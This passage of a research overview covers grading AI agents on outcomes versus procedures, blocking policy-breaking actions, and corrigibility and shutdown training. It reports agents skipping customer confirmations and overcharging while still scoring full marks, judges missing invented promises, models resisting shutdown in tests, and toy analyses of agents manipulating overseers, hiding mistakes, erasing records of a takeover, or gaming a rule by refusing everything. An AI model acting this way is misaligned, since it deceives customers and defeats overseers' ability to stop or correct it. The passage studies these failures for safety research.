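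Some of the confirmed cases closely resemble the booking example. In one, a customer wanted to upgrade a ticket. Mistral quoted $69 extra without looking up the new fares, and the customer agreed to pay it. The system then charged $209. The task required the upgrade, so the final database matched the expected one and the run received full marks. In two others, Kimi agreed with the customer to send a refund to a travel certificate. When the system rejected the certificate, Kimi used a gift card without asking again, and the gift card happened to be the expected answer.

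### Judges that see the reply and judges that see the steps

A grader can also be a language model that reads the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Unlike a database check, this grader may have no record of what actually happened to the booking. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what such a grader misses in a simulated refund support desk. A scripted agent follows the correct procedure, and a program then inserts one fault into a copy of its run. This gives 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, all with known correct verdicts.

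Four of the six types of fault leave the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent may issue a refund without first checking that the customer is eligible. A 14-billion-parameter judge model, given only the request and reply, flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs exactly as often. The judge receives identical input for both runs, so it cannot distinguish them, just as a state-only reward cannot distinguish two histories that end in the same state. When Mohammadi reran the test with newer software for running the model, the rates fell to between 20 and 26 per cent, again with no difference between faulty and clean runs.

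The same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs when it saw every step and was told to check each one. When it still saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the gap between the rates at which it flagged faulty and clean runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points.

The judge still missed faults when it could see the steps. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented promise to its reply, such as saying it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the trace. The judge caught only nine of these, eight of which used the same sentence about a voucher. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of all 400 runs, so seeing the steps did not help it. These figures don't measure how common such faults are in practice. When Mohammadi let a language model run the support desk for 60 episodes, none of its replies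 matched the scripted agent's word for word, and all the faults that an automatic checker found were cases of stopping too early.

### Scoring the steps with rules

Written rules can replace the judge where the procedure is precise enough. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use temporal logic, as in the coffee example, to check the sequence of an agent's tool calls. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a trace is

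C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

Their benchmark generates a correct trace for each task and derives six kinds of rule from it. It gives a weight of 4 to rules about the order of the whole sequence, 3 to the order of particular pairs of calls, 3 to the number of calls to each tool, 2 to taking the right branch, 1.5 to using values given in the task, and 1 to exact inputs, including calculated ones.

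In one of their sample runs, the agent requests a list with the number 42 and receives 8, 2 and 46. It passes each number to a second tool, which returns 11 every time, and a third tool adds the results to get 33. Another agent could process only the first number, guess that the others will also give 11, and add 11, 11 and 11. The table shows both runs' scores under six illustrative rules, using the paper's weights.

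| Rule | Weight | Full run | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, process, process, process, add, in this order | 4 | Kept | Broken |
| List before process | 3 | Kept | Kept |
| Process before add | 3 | Kept | Kept |
| Process exactly three times | 3 | Kept | Broken |
| Request the list with 42 | 1.5 | Kept | Kept |
| Add 11, 11 and 11 | 1 | Kept | Kept |
| **Compliance** | 15.5 | 1 | 1 − 7/15.5 ≈ 0.55 |

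Both agents answer 33, so a grader that sees only the answer gives them the same mark. The shortcut works here because the second tool happens to return the same value three times. With other inputs, the guess would be wrong.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of task with loops, branches and lists. The tools perform simple arithmetic and have uninformative names, so the agent has to follow the stated procedure.

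| Model | Rules on whole sequence kept | Compliance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62% | 0.91 | 99% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 69% | 0.87 | 43% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45% | 0.83 | 83% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29% | 0.79 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 0.74 | 94% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11% | 0.62 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 0.60 | 56% |

Of the six layers, every model did worst on the order of the whole sequence. The models did much better on the rules for branches, inputs and call counts, so they mostly chose the right tools but called them in the wrong order. Models that followed the procedure more closely were not always more accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94 per cent of runs while keeping only 15 per cent of the rules on the whole sequence. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedure more closely but was right less than half the time.

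Some violations of an order rule are minor. Elkoussy and Perez report that models often sent several calls at once when the procedure listed them one after another. The tools in this benchmark always return the same output for the same input, so sending calls together makes no difference when neither needs the other's result. Sending a payment at the same time as the check that should come before it could do real harm.

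### Training on the steps

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score as a reward. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short tasks with the reward

0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × correct answer + 0.25 × similarity to the correct trace.

Similarity is e⁻ᵈ, where d is the weighted number of edits needed to turn one trace into the other. An extra, missing or different call counts as 1, and a call to the right tool with the wrong inputs counts as 0.5. A trace with one extra call and one call with the wrong inputs therefore has a similarity of e⁻¹·⁵ ≈ 0.22.

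On two task patterns absent from training, correct answers rose from 7.7 to 46.2 per cent and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. When the tools had unfamiliar names, correct answers rose by about as much and compliance by 0.125. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the untrained model often called tools repeatedly without making progress. Tasks that combined nested loops with branches remained unsolved.

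These results compare the trained model with the untrained one, not with a model rewarded only for correct answers, so they don't show that the compliance score caused the gains. In most of these tasks the answer depends on results that only the tools supply, so the model might have learned much of the procedure from a reward for correct answers alone. The similarity term also rewards the right steps, separately from the rules. The experiment shows that a small model can learn procedures from a reward based on the trace, but it doesn't measure how much worse the model would have done with a reward based only on the answer.

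Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Elkoussy and Perez used, has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose an airline agent makes four attempts and asks for confirmation in two of them. Each attempt earns 1 if the final database is correct, whether or not the agent asked. If all four succeed, every attempt equals the average, and training neither encourages nor discourages asking. If one of the attempts that asks runs out of turns and earns 0, the average falls to 0.75. The two attempts that skip the question are each 0.25 above it, while the two that ask are on average 0.25 below. Training then pushes the agent towards skipping the question, even though asking is the correct procedure.

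The method predicts that an agent trained on end results alone will begin to skip steps, but none of these studies tested this. Cao and colleagues graded existing models, as did Mohammadi, while Elkoussy and Perez trained theirs on a reward that included the steps. Their evidence that end-state grading misses violations is therefore much stronger than their evidence that it causes them.

### Showing the record, giving instructions and blocking actions

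A company can also keep a record of the task and use it while the agent works, without changing the agent's grading or training. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared several ways of doing this. The agents carried out simulated projects with up to 18 steps, some of which had to wait for others. Over 44 turns, a user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again without wanting them repeated. An episode succeeded only if the agent carried out every step it should have, did nothing else, and repeated a step only when explicitly told to.

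The first agent had only the conversation. The second also saw an accurate checklist on every turn. The third received a direct instruction based on a record of the task, for example that the requested step was already done. The fourth received the same instruction, and a program also rejected any action that the record ruled out. The table gives success rates for ten-step projects.

| What the agent receives | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning on each turn |
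|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Instructions | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Instructions and blocking | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The checklist helped surprisingly little. In one episode, the user mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. The agent replied that the checklist marked this step as done, then ordered the certificate again. An agent can fail to act on a perfect record it can see, which is a different problem from the grader having no record. Writing the record may help more than reading it. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70 per cent of episodes when it kept its own unverified list, and in 55 per cent with the accurate checklist.

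When the models reasoned on each turn, most of these differences shrank, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between instructions alone and instructions with blocking. For Qwen3-235B without reasoning, the difference between those two conditions depended partly on how the scoring treated refusals that quoted an order code.

Blocking works like the gate in the corridor that stays shut for three steps. If the booking system rejects every change made without a confirmation, the agent must ask first to reach the correct database, so even an end-state reward favours the right procedure. But the record the block relies on must be correct. When Zhang and colleagues introduced an average of about 0.8 errors per episode into it, success fell from 98 to 72 per cent. At 6.5 errors per episode, it fell to 6 per cent. Rewording the users' requests also lowered success, because the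 program sometimes matched a request to the wrong step. Success fell from 100 to 78 per cent with blocking and from 92 to 58 per cent with instructions alone.

The benefit also depends on the model and the task. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, blocking actions that broke the policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39 to 54 per cent. It made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted such actions. Another benchmark, PM-Bench, requires the agent to recognise from ordinary text when to act. There, blocking actions based on the program's reading of the text lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score from 63 per cent with the conversation alone to 55 per cent, because most of the blocked actions were due.

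Elkoussy and Perez found a similar difference between kinds of blocking. A system that refused an improper call with a warning, but let it through if the agent immediately repeated it, improved compliance for five of their seven models. A stricter system ended the run after three violations of the same rule, which left the agent no chance to recover, and it gave the worst result of all for four of the models.

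### Duties left undone

A program that blocks actions can stop an agent from doing something too early, but it cannot make the agent take a step it has omitted. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such omissions are a major safety problem. The study ran security tests on programs that coding agents had written and that had already passed functional tests. For each program that failed the security tests, GPT-5.6-Sol read the agent's trace and judged whether the agent had taken a forbidden action, omitted a necessary safety step, or both. With GLM-5.3 as the agent, 56.92 per cent of all runs involved an omitted step and 30.00 per cent involved a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60 and 33.52 per cent. Feng and colleagues do not report a human check of GPT-5.6-Sol's labels.

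In one run, the agent added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup application. The option worked, but the agent had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login remained usable for too long. This flaw is in the final program, so a more thorough check of the end state, such as a test that tries an old login, can find it without looking at the trace.

Other duties arise only because of something the agent did earlier. In one training scenario written by Feng and colleagues, the agent must decrypt a backup into a temporary file and delete that file before it finishes. A leftover file is part of the final state, but a grader needs to know where it came from to recognise it as a problem. If the agent deletes the file at the end, the final state cannot show how long other users could read it.

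The rule "every decryption must be followed by a deletion" is easy to write in temporal logic, but no one can confirm a violation during the run because the deletion may still come. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check such rules only after the run ends. A real system could prevent the agent from finishing while a required action is outstanding, if it tracks which actions are required.

Current models are poor at finding duties that an agent has left undone. Feng and colleagues assembled 240 traces, half of which contained undone duties, and had software engineers check the labels. The best of 14 existing models found 48.97 per cent of the undone duties, and none found the complete set in more than 10 per cent of the traces that had any. Five of the stronger models found an average of 43 per cent when at most four actions followed the point where the first duty arose, and 25 per cent when more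 than sixteen did. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 40,000 artificial traces, found 57.52 per cent. With reminders from this model about outstanding duties, a coding agent completed 15.1 per cent of its tasks securely, up from 6.5 per cent.

### The case for grading only the result

Grading the end state only requires comparing two databases, which takes little compute and gives the same result every time. A language model that judges the steps makes mistakes, and its verdicts may change with the software that runs it. Rules about the steps remove the need for such a judge, but someone has to write them. Elkoussy and Perez could derive theirs from a known correct trace, though they point out that in practice experts in the field would have to write them.

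Grading the result also leaves the agent free to find a good method that nobody anticipated. Rules derived from one correct trace can penalize such methods. Mohammadi wrote a rule that required the support desk's tools to be called in a fixed order. It caught all 50 faults of the type it targeted and raised no false alarms on the scripted runs. But when a language model ran the desk, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 episodes that the existing checker had passed.

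End-state grading can be just as narrow, though, if it accepts only one final database. Cao and colleagues describe a customer with a family emergency who could neither cancel nor change her ticket under the airline's policy. GPT-5 correctly refused both requests, then offered her a new booking, which the policy allowed. Only an unchanged database counted as correct, so the agent would have lost its full mark if it had made the booking. It got the mark only because the simulated customer confirmed the booking and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make it.

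An agent can also satisfy a rule about its steps without doing what the rule was meant to encourage. To detect answers from memory, Elkoussy and Perez required every name and number in an answer about computer code to appear in something the agent had read. An answer with no names or numbers passes automatically. When they told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from evidence or refuse, the share of answers that were correct and passed the rule rose from 0 to 3.4 per cent, while the share that passed without being correct rose from 1.6 to 9.7 per cent. Most of the additional passes were refusals. An agent trained on this rule alone could earn the maximum reward by refusing every question.

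Even the rule "confirm before changing" is hard to write correctly. AgentLTL has an operator that compares the first confirmation with the first change. If a customer hears the fee and declines, no change occurs, and the operator reports a violation although the agent acted correctly. If a customer confirms one change and the agent then makes three, the rule counts as kept. A better rule requires the customer to confirm each particular change before the agent makes it, and is satisfied if no change happens. The confirmation must also cover the price, since otherwise a customer who agreed to pay $69 would count as having confirmed a charge of $209.

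When a requirement is this specific, a designer can still grade only the end state by making the confirmation part of it. The booking system could store each confirmation with its time and the agreed amount, and the grader could check that a matching confirmation preceded every change. The system has to create these records from the customer's own replies, because an agent that can write them itself can record a confirmation without asking anybody.

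## Keeping a human in charge throughout a task

A confirmation step puts a person in charge of only one decision, but many AI safety researchers want people to be able to stop or correct an agent at any point in a task. They call an agent corrigible if it does not interfere with that ability. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a corrigible agent as one that lets people switch it off, repairs the off switch if it breaks, and does not press the switch itself or persuade anyone else to press it.

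### Remaining in control and ending up in control

Byrnes distinguishes preferences about the distant future from all other preferences. "There will be lots of paperclips" is about the distant future, because one can rank future states by their number of paperclips. "The humans will remain in control" describes a course of events. An agent could take control away from people, do as it likes for years, and then hand control back, so that people end up in control without having remained in control.

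Any ranking of end states fails the two-histories test on this pair. Both histories end in the same state, so they get the same rank, although people want only one of them.

Summing a state-only reward over every step can distinguish runs where people stay in control from runs where the agent temporarily takes over. Suppose a run has ten steps, each state shows who is in control, and there is no discounting. A reward of 1 for each step with people in control adds up to 10 if they stay in control throughout and 6 if the agent takes over for four steps. A commenter on Byrnes's essay made a similar point, that remaining in control is just a preference about every future moment. Byrnes uses "future states" more narrowly, to mean what the world is like after the plan is complete.

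The sum still lets the agent trade human control for task reward. If taking over for four steps earns it 5 more from its task, its total reward goes up. Raising the reward for human control above 1.25 per step prevents this, but a takeover that earned more would require a higher reward. The designer could instead give one large bonus at the end if people were in control throughout, which requires one bit to record whether they ever lost control. But once the agent has taken over, it can no longer earn the bonus, so it has no reason to hand control back.

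The end states are identical only if nothing records the takeover. If people remember it, a ranking of end states can penalise those memories, but then the agent can gain by erasing them.

Another commenter argued that whether people have control depends on what would happen if they tried to use it. If the designer penalises only runs in which somebody presses the off switch and the agent keeps going, the agent can avoid the penalty by manipulating people into not pressing the switch. Control in this sense resembles the modal tasks of Skalse and Abate, which depend on what is possible as well as what happens. Byrnes replied that the concept he had in mind would involve causes and counterfactuals.

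### What an ordered pause costs the agent

Suppose an overseer can order the agent in the corridor to wait at P for three steps. With γ = 0.9 and a goal worth 10, obeying lowers the agent's return from 10 to 7.29. If the reward depends only on reaching the goal, the best policy is to ignore the order. If the overseer can enforce the order by locking the way ahead, the agent gains by preventing the order. A two-step detour around the overseer yields a return of 8.1, which is more than the agent would get by waiting.

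*ProCredit* (2026) describes the same effect in the training of language-model agents and calls it a "length tax". With a discount factor of 0.95, three turns spent waiting for a person's answer reduce a final reward of 1 to 0.857. Without discounting, waiting does not reduce the reward, but the agent still gains nothing by it.

Some language models have avoided interruptions in tests, though it is less clear why. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, they learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad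 finds the original result unsurprising, because the models had instructions to finish the task and no reason to accept the interruption. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Unclear instructions may therefore explain much of the resistance.

### Rewarding obedience

Now suppose a sign at P shows the order while it is in force. The order is then part of the state, like the red traffic light, so a state-only reward can depend on it. The table compares four rewards. Each gives 10 for reaching the goal, and some add a bonus for each step spent waiting under the order or a penalty for leaving too early.

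| Addition to the goal reward | No order | Order obeyed | Order ignored | Best policy after an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7.29 | 10 | Ignore it |
| 2 per step of waiting | 10 | 12.71 | 10 | Obey |
| Penalty of 4 for leaving | 10 | 7.29 | 6 | Obey |
| 1 per step of waiting and penalty of 4 for leaving | 10 | 10 | 6 | Obey |

The reward of 2 makes the agent obey, but it also makes an order worth more than no order, so the agent can gain by provoking the overseer into ordering a pause, for example by pretending to malfunction. With the penalty alone, the agent obeys any order it receives, but it is better off if the overseer never gives one, so it has a reason to hide its mistakes.

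In the last row, the added rewards exactly make up for the delay, so the agent obeys but is indifferent to whether an order comes. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar approach to shutdown called utility indifference, which adds a correction that makes shutting down worth as much as continuing. The correction has to be accurate. If the goal in the corridor is worth 12 instead of 10, obeying is worth 11.46 and the agent prefers to avoid orders. If the goal is worth 8, obeying is worth 8.54 and the agent prefers to receive them. Even with the right correction, the agent has no reason to repair a broken sign.

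Thorstad argues that an agent might instead care about respecting the request. A dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but prefers dropping it if its owner tells it to. Similarly, an agent might want to keep running unless somebody asks it to stop. Like the rule about requested coffee, this preference depends on an earlier event. It determines what the agent should do after a request, but not whether a request is good or bad for the agent. A return always compares runs with a request to runs without one, because it scores both on the same scale.

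### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley and colleagues propose training agents to have preferences between many runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, where length is the time until shutdown. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, one coin in a long run, or two coins in another long run. It prefers the two-coin long run to the one-coin long run but has no preference between the short run and either long run. No single score can represent these preferences, because the short run would need the same score as both long runs, which would make the long runs' scores equal. The preferences violate completeness, so even a reward that depends on the whole history of a run cannot express them.

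Thornley and colleagues argue that such an agent would not also choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because outside a simple test no action fixes the length of a run. Resisting shutdown only makes a longer run more likely. They compare the agent to a customer in an ice-cream shop where a wheel picks the flavour. If the customer has no preference between flavours, they won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Likewise, an agent with no preference between run lengths should not spend time or effort changing their probabilities, and resisting shutdown usually takes some of either. They call their argument for this "somewhat speculative", since it assumes that advanced agents will behave like the customer.

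Even if the argument works, it covers shutdown but not a pause. In two runs of 20 steps each, the agent might obey an order to pause in one and avoid the order in the other. Because the runs have the same length, the agent may prefer the one in which it reaches the goal sooner, so the incentive from the corridor remains.

### A training reward that remembers earlier rounds

To train these preferences, Thornley and colleagues put the agent through a series of rounds in the same environment. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

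λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here N is the number of earlier rounds in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a round of this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ = 0.9, and the agent always collects as much as it can. Its reward in the third round is:

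| First two rounds | Short run in round 3 | Long run in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both short | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| One short, one long | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both long | 1.11 | 0.90 |

The same behavior in round 3 can earn three different rewards, depending on what happened in the earlier rounds, so the reward function needs a record of those rounds. Without it, both lengths would earn 1, and always choosing the long run would be as good as choosing at random.

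The agent, by contrast, must not have the record. Over two rounds, an agent that always picks the same length earns 1 + 0.949 = 1.949, one that tosses a coin earns 2.001 on average, and one that alternates earns 2.054. An agent with the record would therefore do best by alternating, which means making a definite choice every time. Thornley and colleagues prevent this by making the rounds look identical to the agent, so the best it can do is toss a coin. This is the opposite of the coffee example, where the robot needed access to the history that its reward used.

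### Results in grids and language models

Thornley and colleagues tested the reward in small grids. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They used two measures:

- Usefulness is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means within reach in a run of the length it chose.
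- Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time.

Ten agents trained with the new reward and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, for 131,072 rounds each. Agents with the ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button, with an average neutrality of 0.199 and usefulness of 0.936. Agents with the new reward had a neutrality of 0.995, which corresponds to a split of about 54 to 46, and a usefulness of 0.900. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the agents with the ordinary reward.

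Dividing by m requires knowing how much an agent could collect, which is unrealistic for complex tasks. In another grid, Thornley and colleagues left out this division, kept one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for all values from 0.1 to 10. At a neutrality of 0.5, the agent still picks the less common length about 11 per cent of the time. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough.

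These agents stored a separate policy for every state and trained on one grid each, so the results give little evidence of how they would behave in new situations. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks. On test tasks, their agents scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on usefulness than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the learning algorithm. They also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reported near-maximum neutrality and usefulness.

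They then gave the language models an unfamiliar choice in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training lowered the average probability of paying from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59 to 1 per cent for Qwen and from 53 to 0 per cent for Llama. This is the most relevant test so far, because the theory predicts that a neutral agent will not pay. Training helped, but Qwen would still pay in almost a third of cases if it chose its actions at random according to these probabilities.

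Language models are also poor at making random choices. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that even leading models fail to sample from simple distributions. When writing multiple-choice questions, they heavily favour the letter C. Cullen and colleagues show that training can correct this for one kind of choice, but a model's other choices may still be biased. A model that keeps notes between rounds could also learn to alternate instead of choosing randomly.

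### The cost of not caring about length

Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them. If the long run in the grid offered a coin worth 100 instead of 3, an agent that always pressed the button would collect 100, while a neutral agent would collect 51 on average. Both would still have a usefulness of 1, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length.

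Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because rewarding the total number of coins would teach the agent to prefer longer runs, which might lead it to resist shutdown. Thorstad replies that whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how likely dangerous resistance is, and considers the existing evidence weak.

Neutrality also does not distinguish between a run ended by an overseer and one ended by an accident. If running out of power counts as the end of a run, a neutral office robot will not spend time recharging just to keep going. Recharging makes a longer run more likely, but it leaves less time for collecting cans in a run of any given length.

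### Any behaviour maximises something

A more general objection to preferences over histories, which Byrnes cites from Rohin Shah, is that any behaviour is optimal for some preference over complete histories. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function could return 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does.

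Byrnes gives the example of a diner who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. This wastes two cents if the diner cares only about the final pizza, but the money is well spent if the diner enjoys making the waiter run back and forth.

Preferences over end states are even more limited. Suppose an agent can get from any room to any other but always stays where it starts. It stays in the kitchen when it could go to the office, so it must rank the kitchen at least as high as the office. It also stays in the office when it could go to the kitchen, so it must rank the office at least as high as the kitchen. The same holds for every pair of rooms, so the agent must rank all final rooms equally.

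A reward that can depend on history can therefore express "keep people in charge", but it can equally express "obey until the last step, then take over". A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that earlier work on corrigibility had already used utility functions over whole histories, and Byrnes accepted the correction. He acknowledges that the problem remains unsolved, so the restriction to end states cannot be the only obstacle.

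### Specifying control and keeping it

Byrnes suggests an agent that scores each plan on two learned concepts, such as "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and combines the scores. He leaves open how the agent would learn these concepts accurately and what it should do when they break down in unfamiliar situations.

One commenter asked him to write the idea down mathematically for a toy environment, and doubted that any weighting would make the agent both safe and useful. Suppose a plan that keeps people in control makes 10 paperclips, and a takeover makes 100. If the agent adds the scores, control must be worth more than 90 paperclips to prevent the takeover. If a new invention lets the takeover make 1,000 paperclips, the same weight is no longer enough.

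Byrnes replied that he did not know how to formalise the concept and had meant only to show that the approach was not doomed. He later said he had become somewhat more sceptical of this research direction.

He also considers whether an agent might remove its own concern for human control. A plan to do so would score badly on that concern, so the agent should reject it. He admits this argument does not rule out accidental changes.

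The commenter also worried about actions that seem harmless individually but eventually leave people powerless. Suppose an agent ignores any change below 2 per cent, and each of its 100 actions reduces people's influence by 1 per cent of what remains. The agent ignores every reduction, yet people end up with only about 37 per cent of their original influence. To detect the loss, the agent has to compare people's present influence with their starting level, so the state must include a record of that level.
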